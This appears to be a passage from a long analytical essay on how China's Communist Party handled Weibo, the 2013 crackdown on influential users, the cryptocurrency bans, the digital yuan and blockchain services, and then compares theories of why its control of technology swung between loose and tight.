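In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Distress messages and pictures appeared on microblogs, and millions of people shared them within minutes. Users were soon arguing about the Party itself. Creemers (2016) writes in *Cyber China* that propaganda officials were visibly unable to manage the news. They were used to supervising trained journalists at state-owned outlets, and seem to have underestimated how quickly social media would grow.

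The authorities then tried to make users identifiable. Regulations had called for real-name registration since the mid-2000s, but companies did not want to annoy their users and officials rarely insisted. In December 2011 the city of Beijing ordered microblog companies to collect real names, under rules overseen by Lu Wei, a propaganda official. The requirement took effect in March 2012, but three years later the companies had still not fully applied it. *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) found that the requirement might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects.

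That spring, after the leadership dismissed the senior politician Bo Xilai, rumours of a coup spread on Weibo. According to AFP (2014), Sina switched off comments for three days. It also began suspending users for 48 hours after five "sensitive" posts.

### The campaign against influential users

In January 2013 officials began summoning popular users for warnings, a practice known as being "asked to tea". According to Farris's *Seven Bottom Lines*, Kai-fu Lee, a former head of Google China, responded by writing on Weibo that from then on he would discuss only east, west and north, and only Monday to Friday. The missing words, "south" and "weekend", make up the name of *Southern Weekend*, a newspaper whose journalists were then protesting against censorship.

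In April, Ren Xianliang, a provincial propaganda official, complained in a Party journal that microblogs had undermined the ban on private media. He wanted officials to silence some influential users and cultivate others who would praise the Party's policies. He soon became deputy head, under Lu Wei, of the national internet office, the forerunner of the Cyberspace Administration.

Lu had invited Big Vs to friendly dinners, but on 10 August he gathered some of them at the state broadcaster and gave them seven limits. They were to respect the law, the socialist system, the national interest, citizens' rights, public order, morality and the accuracy of information. State media reported that the celebrities had agreed, although Global Voices' *China Gives Internet Celebrities a Guide for Self-Censorship* (2013) records suspicions that the authorities had invented the endorsement. Later that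 month, in a secret speech that leaked, Xi Jinping called the internet the most important battlefield for public opinion. He said the Party must "encourage the good ones and restrain the bad ones" among online opinion leaders.

On 23 August, according to the China Media Project, police detained Charles Xue, a Chinese-American investor with 12 million followers, on charges of soliciting prostitution. State television paraded him, and many people saw his detention as punishment for what he had written online.

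Police also detained hundreds of less famous users. Two of them, Qin Zhihui and Yang Xiuyu, worked in online marketing. A court found that they had spread false stories after the Wenzhou crash to promote themselves, and sentenced them to three and four years in prison. A Beijing newspaper reported that by November the authorities had "handled" at least 100,000 accounts for breaching the seven limits.

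### The rule on 5,000 views and 500 shares

On 6 September 2013 China's highest court and highest prosecutors' office issued a joint interpretation of the criminal law, effective four days later. Someone who defamed another person online could now go to prison for up to three years if people viewed the post 5,000 times or shared it 500 times. Normally the victim had to bring the case, but the state could prosecute if the post had seriously harmed social order or national interests. Spreading false information that disturbed social order could bring up to five years in prison.

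Writers cannot control how many people share their posts, so those with the most followers had the most to fear. In *China's new rules for online expression*, Creemers (2013) predicted that a few prosecutions would be enough to frighten people. An official promised that people who exposed corruption would not face charges for getting some details wrong. Creemers doubted that this would protect them, because local authorities appointed the local judges who would apply the rule.

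Li and Hallin (2024), in *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment*, examined 554 judgments for defamation and breach of the peace between September 2013 and the end of 2021. The state brought 298 of the cases and won convictions in 95.3% of them, while private citizens won convictions in 30% of theirs. In the state's cases, the alleged victims were mostly officials or others close to the authorities, and the truth of a post was not the courts' main concern. Even if the database is missing many judgments, 298 prosecutions in eight years is very few for a country with hundreds of millions of internet users, so Creemers was probably right that the rule would work mainly by deterrence.

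### Posting and user numbers

Estimates of the crackdown's effect vary widely because researchers counted different things. The best-known estimate comes from East China Normal University, which tracked 1.6 million Weibo users for *The Daily Telegraph*. ChinaFile's *Closing Time?* (2014) gives the university's count of heavy users, those who posted at least 40 times a day on 20 or more days in a month. The government-linked China Internet Network Information Center surveyed users of all microblogs, and International Business Times' *Number Of Chinese Microbloggers Fell, Due To Censorship And Competition* reports the results.

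| Measure | 2012 | 2013 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users in the university's sample, December | 300,394 | 114,062 | −62% | ChinaFile |
| Users of all Chinese microblogs, end of year | 308.6 million | 280.8 million | −9% | International Business Times |
| Weibo's monthly users, December | 96.7 million | 129.1 million | +34% | Weibo |
| All posts on Weibo, whole year | – | – | About −30% | Qin and colleagues |
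| Posts on conflicts, protests, strikes and corruption, whole year | – | – | Almost none | Qin and colleagues |

The university's figures are only a rough guide. The Sunday Times' *How China silenced its online critics* (2014) reports almost 430,000 heavy users in March 2012, who would have written at least 340 million posts that month. But it gives the whole sample's total for the month as 83.8 million posts, so at least one figure must be wrong or mislabelled. Sina also objected that the sample did not represent all of Weibo. If the figures are roughly right, heavy use fell by about 30% between March and December 2012, well before the crackdown.

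The main rival explanation is that people moved to WeChat, where they could talk privately with friends. The survey agency blamed such apps for the fall in microblog users, though it is linked to the government and had good reason not to mention the crackdown. Qin and colleagues found that total posts fell by about 30% while posts about protests and corruption barely changed, which also supports this explanation. If fear had caused most of the decline, those posts should have fallen furthest. Much of what disappeared was probably personal chat.

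However, annual totals could hide a drop in the last four months of 2013, after the arrests began. The university's researchers found that daily posts in their sample halved within two weeks of Xue's arrest, which is very fast for a gradual move to another app. *How does the Chinese government manage social media?* reports that the official count of microblog users rose to 331 million in June 2013 before falling, so the whole decline that year came in the half-year of the crackdown. But Tencent also released a major new version of WeChat, with games and payments, that August.

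Influential users had already begun to post less. In data published by the South China Morning Post, 4,500 accounts with more than 50,000 followers posted 11.2% less per day in August than earlier in the year. Counts of posts or users also don't measure reach, since they give a silenced Big V the same weight as an unknown student. He Weifang, a liberal law professor who closed his account, said that many people he knew had left and that he was tired of being attacked. The crackdown may have pushed people towards WeChat, so the two explanations partly overlap.

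Weibo's own figures are consistent with a fall in posting, because the company counted people as active even if they only read posts. It was preparing to sell shares, so it had a reason to choose a generous measure, but it had used the same one the year before.

### Why the Party had tolerated Weibo

The Party's censors had never tried to remove all criticism. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones were deleted. Harsh criticism of the government or its leaders did not make a post more likely to be deleted. Censors instead removed posts about events that might bring people into the streets, even when the posts supported the government. After police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April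 2011, for example, both posts about him and deletions surged.

Most of this evidence comes from blogs and discussion forums. The journalist David Wertime (2014), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, saw little reason to think the government treated microblogs differently. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, challenged the finding by pointing to official consultations, in which the state asks the public to comment on policy. Censors could spare criticism the state had invited and still remove other criticism.

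Qin and colleagues explain what the leadership could gain by leaving complaints visible. They searched 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found more than 2.5 million with words linked to protest and 5.3 million with words linked to corruption. In the random samples they read, only about a third of the posts with protest words were about protests, which still suggests hundreds of thousands of such posts.

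Such posts gave warning of unrest. Qin and colleagues tested a simple alarm that went off whenever someone in a city posted a word related to strikes. It would have caught 115 of 130 large strikes a day in advance. It would also have gone off on 30% of days, nearly always falsely, but they estimated that staff could check three years of alarms for the whole country in about 2,080 hours.

Chengdu shows how officials could use advance warning from Weibo. In 2013 people there used Weibo to call for a protest on Saturday 4 May against a chemical plant. The city government declared that weekend working days and ordered students to attend school. Only a few hundred people protested, while a similar protest in Kunming that day drew more than 10,000.

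Weibo also helped Beijing watch its own officials. Local leaders control the local press and can distort reports to their superiors, but they did not control Weibo's censors. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials later charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who were not. Between two and seven months before the charges, the officials later charged appeared in an average of 3.9 posts mentioning corruption, and the others in 0.4. Investigating everyone named in at least one such post would have caught 67 of the 200. The comparison shows that the posts were useful, but not how often investigators used them.

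This information let the leadership see local protests sooner, but social media also gave it more protests to deal with. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found that, despite the censorship, social media spread protests and strikes from city to city and protests from one cause to another, such as from corruption to pollution.

The evidence fits delayed control better than a trap. Officials warned the Big Vs for months before the main arrests, which gave critics time to fall silent. Qin and colleagues also found that people who wrote about protests or corruption did not disappear from Weibo any sooner than other users.

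Regulatory lag explains part of the delay. Several agencies shared responsibility for the internet, and Wertime thinks the Party realised "somewhat belatedly" that social media threatened its control over its message. But the government had closed most microblogs at once in 2009 and could have done so again. Instead, it tightened control after the Wenzhou crash and the Bo affair. Xi became leader in late 2012, which probably made the final crackdown harsher, though the tightening had begun under his predecessor.

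### The company after 2013

Weibo easily survived the crackdown as a business. Its net loss shrank from $102.5 million in 2012 to $38.1 million in 2013. In January 2014 its users set a record for Lunar New Year posts, according to The Next Web (2014), and the company listed its shares in New York that April. Weibo (2025) reported 578 million monthly users in September 2025, and Weibo (2026) reported 561 million in June 2026, about four times as many as at the end of 2013. Weibo (2026) also reported a quarterly operating profit of $118.9 million. Nobody can say how large the company would have become without the crackdown.

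The crackdown mainly damaged Weibo as a place where people independent of the state led national arguments about politics. Celebrity news, advertising and jokes carried on. In October 2013 the head of the *People's Daily* office that monitors public opinion said the Big Vs had lost much of their influence and that Party and government accounts were increasingly taking their place. Qin and colleagues estimate that Weibo had about 600,000 accounts linked to the government, state media and public bodies such as schools and hospitals.

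Users who moved to WeChat soon came under similar restrictions. In August 2014 the internet regulator required Tencent to verify the identity of anyone who ran a public account, which strangers could read, and to register them with the authorities. All WeChat users had to promise to respect Lu Wei's seven limits, which the regulations did not define.

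## Banning cryptocurrency while building state digital money

The Party treated digital money more severely than it had treated the internet. It banned trade in cryptocurrency, which is digital money that no central bank issues, while the central bank built its own digital currency. Unlike filtering, this strategy of substitution bans the open form of a technology, which anyone can join, and offers an alternative that the state runs or licenses.

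### What a blockchain does

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers. The computers group new transactions into blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Altering an old payment would change its block's fingerprint and every later one, so the other computers would detect it. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, has used this method since 2009. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a numerical puzzle, which takes a lot of electricity, and the winner receives new bitcoins.

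Bitcoin troubled the Party for two reasons. First, no company runs it, so officials had nobody they could tell to freeze an account or reverse a payment, whereas they could call Sina to have a post removed from Weibo. Second, it let people move money out of the country. China limits how much foreign currency residents can buy each year, but a resident could buy bitcoins with yuan in Shanghai and sell them for dollars in Los Angeles without a bank handling the transfer across the border.

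The shared record itself appealed to officials. Every payment stays on it, so an agency that knows who owns each address can follow money from one holder to the next. Government departments could also work from a single copy instead of keeping separate files.

### The restrictions of 2013 and 2017

Officials had already dealt with one private digital currency. Tencent launched Q-coin in 2002 to sell things like electronic greeting cards, and people began trading it for real goods. *Bitcoin's Uncertain Future in China* (Gloudeman, 2014) reports that the central bank, the People's Bank of China, effectively ended this trade in 2009 by ruling that people could exchange virtual currencies only for virtual goods. Stopping the trade was easy because Tencent issued the coins.

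Bitcoin became popular in China in 2013, after state television broadcast a half-hour documentary about it. By October some merchants on Taobao were accepting it, and BTC China, where people traded bitcoins for yuan, had overtaken the leading exchange, which was in Japan. The price of a bitcoin reached nearly $1,200 in November.

On 5 December 2013 the People's Bank barred banks and payment systems from handling bitcoins. It said it wanted to protect the yuan's legal status, prevent money laundering and keep the financial system stable. Private individuals could still trade at their own risk (Mcdonald, 2013, *China bars banks from handling bitcoins*). Within two weeks BTC China had to stop taking yuan deposits, and bitcoin's price in China fell to less than half its peak.

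The exchanges then took customers' money through their own corporate bank accounts, until the central bank pressed commercial banks to close those too. But in April 2014 the central bank's governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, said publicly that banning Bitcoin was out of the question because central banks had not started it, and he compared it to collectible stamps. Gloudeman noted that the authorities tended to warn companies privately without announcing a ban. As with Weibo, the authorities restricted a service they could have closed, although here they cut its links to the banks within months of Bitcoin becoming popular.

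By 2017 start-ups were raising money from the public through "initial coin offerings", in which they sold tokens they had just invented. The People's Bank examined a large number of their prospectuses. Caixin's *China Claws Back at Cryptocurrencies With Ban on Initial Coin Offerings* (2017) quotes a source as saying that more than 90% of the offerings might involve fraud or illegal fundraising, and that less than 1% had put the money into real projects. These figures came from regulators who were about to impose a ban, but coin offerings in other countries also had a poor record.

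On 4 September seven agencies stopped all such sales. According to Debevoise (2017), an American law firm, they also ordered issuers to refund investors and told the platforms involved to stop exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Caixin's *Chinese Authorities Warn Against Illegal Crypto Fundraising* (2018) reports that many of the large exchanges then moved abroad.

### Xi's endorsement and the ban of 2021

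On 24 October 2019, Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on blockchain and called for China to develop the technology faster, four months after Facebook announced plans for a private digital currency, Libra. Xinhua's *Xi stresses development, application of blockchain technology* (2019) lists the uses he had in mind, including lending to small companies, managing risk in banks, supervision by government agencies, and sharing government data between departments and regions. Xi also wanted the technology to be "safe and controllable" and China to have more influence over international standards.

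All these uses involve a record shared among known organisations, and none requires a currency or lets strangers join. Xi mentioned digital asset trading only as one of the fields where blockchain was already used. Investors took his remarks as support for cryptocurrency, and the price of Bitcoin jumped the next day. The *People's Daily* soon warned readers that support for blockchain was no reason to speculate in cryptocurrency.

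In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, and provinces began closing mines. Ten bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, the police ministry and the highest court, then signed the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, dated 15 September. The notice made all cryptocurrency business illegal, including exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, publishing prices and serving Chinese residents from abroad.

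Because Bitcoin had no operator, the authorities put pressure on everyone around it who had a licence or an address in China:

- Banks and payment companies could not open accounts or move money for cryptocurrency businesses.
- Internet companies could not host or advertise them, and had to report any they found.
- Employees in China of foreign exchanges became legally liable.
- Market regulators had to keep words such as "cryptocurrency" out of company names.

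The notice warned that courts could treat an investor's contracts as void if the investment offended "public order and good morals", and that the investor would then bear the loss. It did not make owning bitcoins a crime.

### How the digital yuan works

The People's Bank began studying a digital currency in 2014, when Bitcoin trading was still legal, and started trials of the digital yuan, or e-CNY, in late 2019. The project developed alongside the policy of restricting cryptocurrency, so the bank did not design it to fill a gap left by the 2021 ban.

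Suppose a shopper in Suzhou wanted 500 digital yuan during the trials. Her bank opened a wallet on her phone and exchanged 500 yuan from her deposit account for 500 digital yuan. The bank had obtained them from the central bank, the People's Bank of China, which issued them. She could then pay a shop, which received the money immediately. Like banknotes, digital yuan were a debt of the central bank and earned no interest.

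The banks had little reason to promote the digital currency. In *Deputy Governor of the PBC Explains in Detail* (Lu, 2025), Lu Lei of the People's Bank acknowledges that each conversion took a deposit out of the banking system and left the banks with less money to lend. The banks also had to provide the wallets, keep them secure and check for money laundering, even though the currency was legally the central bank's responsibility.

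On 1 January 2026 the People's Bank changed the rules so that the balance in a bank's digital yuan wallet is a debt of that bank, which can manage it like other deposits. Deposit insurance covers the balance, and the bank must pay interest on it if the customer has registered under their real name. Xinhua Silk Road (2026) reports that the interest rate was initially the same as on ordinary deposits. Payment companies that are not banks must hold reserves equal to all the digital yuan in their customers' wallets. The People's Bank still sets the technical standards and runs the central system, but for most users the digital yuan has become a bank deposit with some extra functions. One is the smart contract, a program that releases money when a condition is met. For example, a customer who prepays for twenty swimming lessons could have the money released one lesson at a time.

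The central bank's stated policy is to keep small payments anonymous and large ones traceable. During the trials, people could open a basic wallet with only a phone number, but with low limits on what they could hold and spend. Shops could not see who they were, but the police could find out because Chinese phone numbers are registered to real names. Lu describes a single global ledger and direct data links that give regulators information closer to real time, but he does not specify how much personal detail they receive.

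The digital yuan probably adds less to surveillance than many people assume, because Alipay and WeChat Pay already record most everyday purchases. Since 2018, their payments from bank accounts have also gone through a clearing house that the People's Bank supervises. The digital yuan lets officials see payments without going through Ant Group or Tencent.

Very little of this relies on a blockchain. Yi Gang, Zhou Xiaochuan's successor as governor of the People's Bank, says in Pekingnology's *Yi Gang on China's Digital Yuan* that a distributed blockchain could not handle so many transactions and that the central bank had to manage its own liabilities centrally. The second reason has been weaker since January 2026, when wallet balances became the commercial banks' liabilities. Lu still argues that ordinary accounts are cheaper and faster for mass payments. The People's Bank uses blockchains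 mainly where no single institution is in charge, as in mBridge, a system several countries' central banks use to settle payments with one another.

### The Blockchain-based Service Network

The state's main attempt to spread blockchain itself is the Blockchain-based Service Network (BSN), which opened for commercial use in April 2020. The State Information Center, a government research body, backed it together with China Mobile, the bank-card network China UnionPay and Red Date, a private technology company. Much like a cloud-computing service, the BSN rents out computers in many cities with blockchain software already installed, so a small company can build an application without buying its own machines.

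Its blockchains in mainland China are permissioned, meaning an operator decides who may join. Suppose a port, a customs office and three banks want to share shipping documents. The operator admits each under its registered name and gives it a copy of the record. Because the members know who the others are, their computers can agree on new entries by a kind of vote, without mining. A court that objects to an entry knows whom to order to correct it. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can join under a pseudonym, users pay fees in the network's own cryptocurrency, and no single operator can remove an entry.

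The BSN has also adapted software from public blockchains for use in China. It removed the cryptocurrency, so users pay in yuan, and it kept control over who runs the computers. A separate international service connects foreign developers to the public networks themselves. In 2023 the BSN and the police ministry introduced RealDID, an identity system that shows websites a string of characters instead of a user's name but lets the ministry confirm the real name.

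A permissioned blockchain is useful when several organisations want a common record and none wants another to hold the only copy. But if they all accept one operator, an ordinary database can often do the same work faster. There is little independent evidence of how many businesses rely on the BSN.

### Bitcoin mining after the ban

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a British research group, measured China's share of Bitcoin mining with data from companies that pool miners' computing power. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports the centre's figures up to August 2021, and the centre published the next set in May 2022. Luxor, a mining services company, has made more recent estimates by combining pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run. *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (TheMinerMag, 2025) reports one of these estimates, and *Global Hashrate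 Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the newest.

| Period | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| Just before the June 2021 crackdown | About 38% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | 0% declared | Rauchs |
| September 2021 to January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | TheMinerMag |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

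The 38% figure is inferred from how much the whole network shrank in June 2021. China's share had therefore halved before the crackdown, and the ban cannot explain that part of the decline.

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Miners could hide their location by connecting through servers abroad. Rauchs suspected this at the time because Ireland and Germany suddenly accounted for about 9% of the world total, despite little or no known growth in mining there. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* describes miners who seem to have hidden their activity until they thought it was safe. Some of the apparent revival that winter was probably mining that had never stopped.

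The share has since fallen by more than a third, although Luxor's estimates and Cambridge's may not be fully comparable. Philpot attributes the latest decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin's price had also fallen by about half since October 2025, which made older machines unprofitable everywhere. But in the year to mid-2026, the computing power of China's miners fell by 8% while that of American miners rose by 7%. China is still the third-largest mining country, five years after the ban. In February 2026 regulators again ordered existing mining projects to close, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

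### How much people use the digital yuan

By the end of September 2026 people and organisations had made 4.3 billion payments in digital yuan, worth about 31 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). The total value had nearly doubled in ten months. In September alone there were 99.67 million payments, worth 1.87 trillion yuan.

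Chinese banks handled about 185 billion mobile payments in 2023, worth some 555 trillion yuan. The digital yuan's total for September 2026 was less than 1% of that year's monthly average by number of payments and about 4% by value. Payment companies such as Alipay handled more than a trillion online payments in 2023, or roughly a thousand for every payment now made in digital yuan.

Companies and public bodies, rather than shoppers, seem to account for most of the value of payments and for its recent growth. The number of payments in September 2026 was 12% higher than a year earlier, but their value was 123% higher, so the average payment doubled to nearly 19,000 yuan. Even if individuals had made every payment that month, there would have been fewer than one for every two of the 230 million personal wallets opened through the official app by November 2025.

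The Block's *China to let banks pay interest on digital yuan to drive adoption* says that adoption has remained a challenge despite the government's efforts. The digital yuan was competing with two apps that people already used for almost everything. Banning cryptocurrency did little to help because hardly anyone in China had used bitcoin for everyday purchases. Cross-border payments may be a better opening, and China Daily's *Digital yuan use gathering pace* (2026) reports growing commercial use there. But by November 2025, payments through the cross-border platform mBridge had totaled only 387 billion yuan, equal to about 2% of the value of all digital yuan payments.

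### The debate over yuan stablecoins

In 2025 some Chinese companies and economists proposed stablecoins as an option between public cryptocurrency and the digital yuan. A stablecoin is a token, usually on a public blockchain, whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, nearly always one US dollar. Unlike Bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer whom officials can instruct. But once the issuer has sold the tokens, people it doesn't know can pass them to one another abroad without using a Chinese bank.

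Hong Kong, which has its own currency and financial laws, began licensing stablecoin issuers on 1 August 2025. The retailer JD.com and Ant Group had already urged the People's Bank to allow stablecoins pegged to the yuan there, according to a Reuters report cited in The Block's *Chinese tech giants JD, Ant Group urge central bank* (2025). In August Reuters reported that the State Council was preparing a plan to promote the yuan abroad, which might include a stablecoin. Supporters thought a stablecoin could help the yuan compete with the dollar. But China restricts both the conversion of yuan and foreigners' access to its financial markets, which Fortune (2025) described as a larger obstacle. A stablecoin would not remove those restrictions, and officials would be unlikely to accept one that helped people evade them.

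Zhou Xiaochuan, who in 2014 had ruled out banning Bitcoin, argued against stablecoins at a closed meeting in July. According to Bloomberg's *Former PBOC Chief Zhou Pushes Back Against China Stablecoin Idea* (2025), he warned that speculation in them could undermine financial stability and doubted that China needed them. In October the People's Bank and the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told Ant and JD.com to pause their plans in Hong Kong.

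On 6 February 2026, eight agencies replaced the 2021 notice with a new one. They kept the ban on cryptocurrency and prohibited anyone from issuing a yuan stablecoin abroad without approval, citing risks to monetary sovereignty, according to Bloomberg's *China Bars Unapproved Issuance of Yuan Stablecoins Abroad* (2026). Because the rule bars only unapproved issuance, the government could still license a yuan stablecoin later.

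The same notice made some allowance for tokens that represent real assets, such as a share in the income from a loan. Caixin (2026) describes it as China's first regulatory framework for these tokens, under the securities regulator. Louis Wan, who heads a company in the business, told Dawn that separating them from banned currencies was a milestone.

### Two verdicts

One view is that the Party kept the useful part of the technology and discarded the rest. Caixin's *Why China Is Right to Reject Stablecoins* (2025), a commentary, calls the preference for the digital yuan a calculated move to protect monetary sovereignty and national security. The bans kept cryptocurrency out of Chinese banks and shops, and they probably saved many people from fraudulent coin offerings. The state also kept control over money. Some capital surely still leaves through cryptocurrency, but no Chinese bank or licensed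 company can openly help.

The other verdict is that the Party lost the innovation behind blockchain and kept only the name. Bitcoin let strangers agree on who owned what without trusting an operator. The BSN has an operator, and the digital yuan mostly runs on accounts. Entrepreneurs who wanted to build on open blockchains had to leave China. Binance started in Shanghai in July 2017, moved out after the September ban and became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chinese companies still make most of the world's Bitcoin mining machines, however, so the loss was not total.

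The first verdict is right about control but overstates the technological benefit. Officials could already trace payments through banks and Alipay, so they already had most of the "useful part" they kept. China's losses are harder to judge because nobody has measured them the way economists measured the loss of Google. Much of the cryptocurrency business abroad has been speculation, which a government could reasonably decide to do without. Stablecoins are the strongest counterexample, because people abroad use them for payments and two of China's largest companies wanted to issue their own.

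## Why the cases came out differently

The Party gave some of its nuclear physicists armed guards and access to foreign newspapers, but drove cryptocurrency exchanges out of the country. A good explanation has to account for both decisions, and for the times when the Party changed its mind about the same people or service.

| | Scientists at CAS, 1957 | Bomb, missile and satellite | 863 Program | Internet | Weibo | Cryptocurrency |
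|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who handled it | A few senior scientists | Vetted staff | Appointed experts and their teams | The public | The public | The public |
| Could strangers use it to organise? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mainly to move money |
| Could officials separate the useful part from the feared part? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only by giving up its openness |
| Foreign threat | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |
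| State substitute | None | None | None | Licensed Chinese companies | Party and government accounts, in part | Digital yuan |
| How long control lagged | Weeks | No lag | No lag | A few years | About four years | Months for banks, eight years for a full ban |
| What became of the technology | Research continued, with losses | Met its main goals by 1970 | Gradual catching up | Large industry, some lost innovation | The company kept growing | Exchanges left, some mining stayed |
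| What became of control | Restored | Kept over goals, lost to rival factions for a time after 1966 | Kept over politics | Kept, with gaps | Restored | Kept over banks, with gaps elsewhere |

The foreign threat ratings mainly measure military danger. Party leaders also saw foreign ideas as a threat, and by that standard the internet and Weibo would rate higher.

### Foreign threat

Danger from abroad seems to have made the Party more tolerant of experts in the bomb programme, but it made scientists' position worse during the Korean War. China was already fighting American troops when the Thought Remolding campaign drove scientists to suicide. Wang quotes a 1951 commentary in which the *People's Daily* asked scientists who still sent papers to American institutions whether they were not afraid that the blood of Chinese and Korean soldiers would taint their reports.

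By 1955 the fighting in Korea had stopped, yet scientists' standing rose because the leadership now wanted a bomb. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, but this did not protect the staff of Plant 221 from the purge. A foreign threat can evidently make leaders want a weapon without making them trust the people who can build it. In 1986 Deng gave experts authority even though China was safer than it had been for generations.

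In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) propose a related explanation, that China's leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government promoted AI with very few rules. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020, Chinese companies dominated the facial recognition market, and the Party felt able to discipline the whole technology industry.

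This fits 1986, when four scientists persuaded Deng that China was about to miss its chance. It may also fit 1966, since Wang writes that the bomb's success had strengthened Mao's position before he launched the Cultural Revolution. It fits Weibo less well, because the Party tightened control there after political shocks rather than technological successes. Singer and Sheehan also find that technological confidence and economic growth moved in the same direction until 2025, so the leaders may have cracked down in 2020 partly because they thought the economy could absorb the damage.

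### Type of technology

The clearest division in the table is between technologies handled by a limited number of known people and those open to the public. The Party gave experts technical freedom in the weapons programmes and in 863, but restricted all three public technologies. Its regulators seem to make a similar distinction. In the interview *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang says the Cyberspace Administration worries most about platforms large enough to mobilise public opinion. The agency has required security assessments for such services since 2018.

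The power to organise people does not explain all the differences, though. The Party treated Bitcoin more harshly than Weibo, although Bitcoin is poorly suited to organising protests. It probably mattered more that Bitcoin had no operator for officials to instruct and that it let people move money out of the country.

The table's answers on whether officials could separate the useful part of a technology from the feared part are also somewhat circular, because they partly reflect how hard officials had worked on the problem, as well as what the technology was like beforehand. The internet, for example, became easier to filter after officials routed foreign traffic through a few gateways in the 1990s. In 2000, Bill Clinton would have said that officials could not separate the two parts.

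The type of technology also cannot explain why the Party changed its treatment of the same people. Physicists were far less safe in 1968 than in 1962, although nuclear physics had not become any easier for strangers to misuse.

### The leader of the day

Leaders clearly made a difference. Mao could turn students and workers against the officials who protected scientists, and Deng settled intellectuals' class status after Zhou Enlai had twice failed to do so.

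But the same leader could act inconsistently. In 1957, Mao approved an exemption for scientists during a campaign he had started. Deng helped run that campaign, then became the scientists' most important patron two decades later. Xi's rise also can't fully explain the crackdown on Weibo, because the authorities had begun to restrict it before he took over.

A change of leader probably explains why the 1983 campaign left the laboratories alone when Mao's campaigns had not, but it cannot explain reversals under a single leader.

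### Suttmeier's cycle

The political scientist Richard Suttmeier tried to explain such reversals in *Research and Revolution* (1974). According to Tien's summary of the book in *Book Review* (1976), the Party alternated between two ways of running science. Under the "bureaucratic-professional" model, scientists did research and teaching within a hierarchy, much as they did in the Soviet Union. Under the "mobilization" model, officials, technical staff, and workers or peasants formed joint teams, and the Party encouraged ordinary people to experiment.

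Suttmeier uses "mobilization" to mean mass politics, almost the opposite of how the Party built the bomb. He divided the years 1949–71 into organisation building (1949–57), the Great Leap Forward (1957–61), consolidation (1961–66), and radical destruction and reconstruction (1966–71).

Wang finds that basic research under Mao largely followed the pattern, but the nuclear weapons projects kept going through both kinds of period. Thought Remolding also fits poorly, because it fell in the middle of the years Suttmeier assigned to organisation building.

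Nathan (1976), in *Policy Oscillations in the People's Republic of China*, criticised the idea that Chinese policy swung between left and right. He noted that scholars mostly agreed about the cycles of 1955 to 1962 but not about the early 1950s. For the years after 1962, some saw two major cycles, some saw more numerous, subtler ones, and others thought that long-term change had replaced the cycles. If specialists cannot agree on how many cycles there were, the theory can fit almost any history. Mass campaigns have also not taken over China's research institutes since Mao died, so Suttmeier's cycle describes one era at best.

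### Regulation that does too little, then too much

In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), Angela Zhang explains in more detail what drives the swings, at least for private companies. In her account, the leaders lack information because they are generalists who leave the details to regulators. While the leaders are promoting an industry, regulators avoid anything that might slow it down and have little reason to report its problems. Companies lobby for lenient treatment, and censorship muffles public complaints. The problems grow until they threaten social stability. The leaders then demand action, agencies compete to show their loyalty, and the courts do little to restrain them.

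In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang explains that regulators let Alibaba and Tencent buy other firms for more than a decade with little scrutiny. This was partly because both companies used the offshore ownership structure that Sina had pioneered, and the commerce ministry avoided reviewing mergers that involved it.

In late 2020, regulators stopped the share listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group two days before it was due. On Christmas Eve the antitrust agency announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, whose shares lost more than $100 billion in value the next day. Four months later, the agency fined Alibaba only $2.8 billion. By March 2022 China's technology giants were worth $2 trillion less than at their peak, and regulators were starting to ease off.

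Some scholars doubt that a lack of information was the main cause. Zhang cites the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, who note that the regulatory gaps and the inequality had existed for years. They think Xi's government started the campaign mainly to let officials prove their loyalty and competence before the 2022 Party congress. Zhang thinks regulators had genuine concerns about Ant, which presented itself as a technology company to avoid the rules for financial firms.

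Zhang's account fits the coin offerings of 2017 well, since regulators acted only after start-ups had raised a lot of money from the public. It fits Weibo less well. The leadership could read people's complaints there and had reasons to leave them up, so it did not lack information in the way Zhang describes. The bomb programme is consistent with the account, although the account was not meant to cover secret weapons work. Information reached the leadership much more directly in that case, because Zhou ran the central commission himself and the test commanders reported to him.

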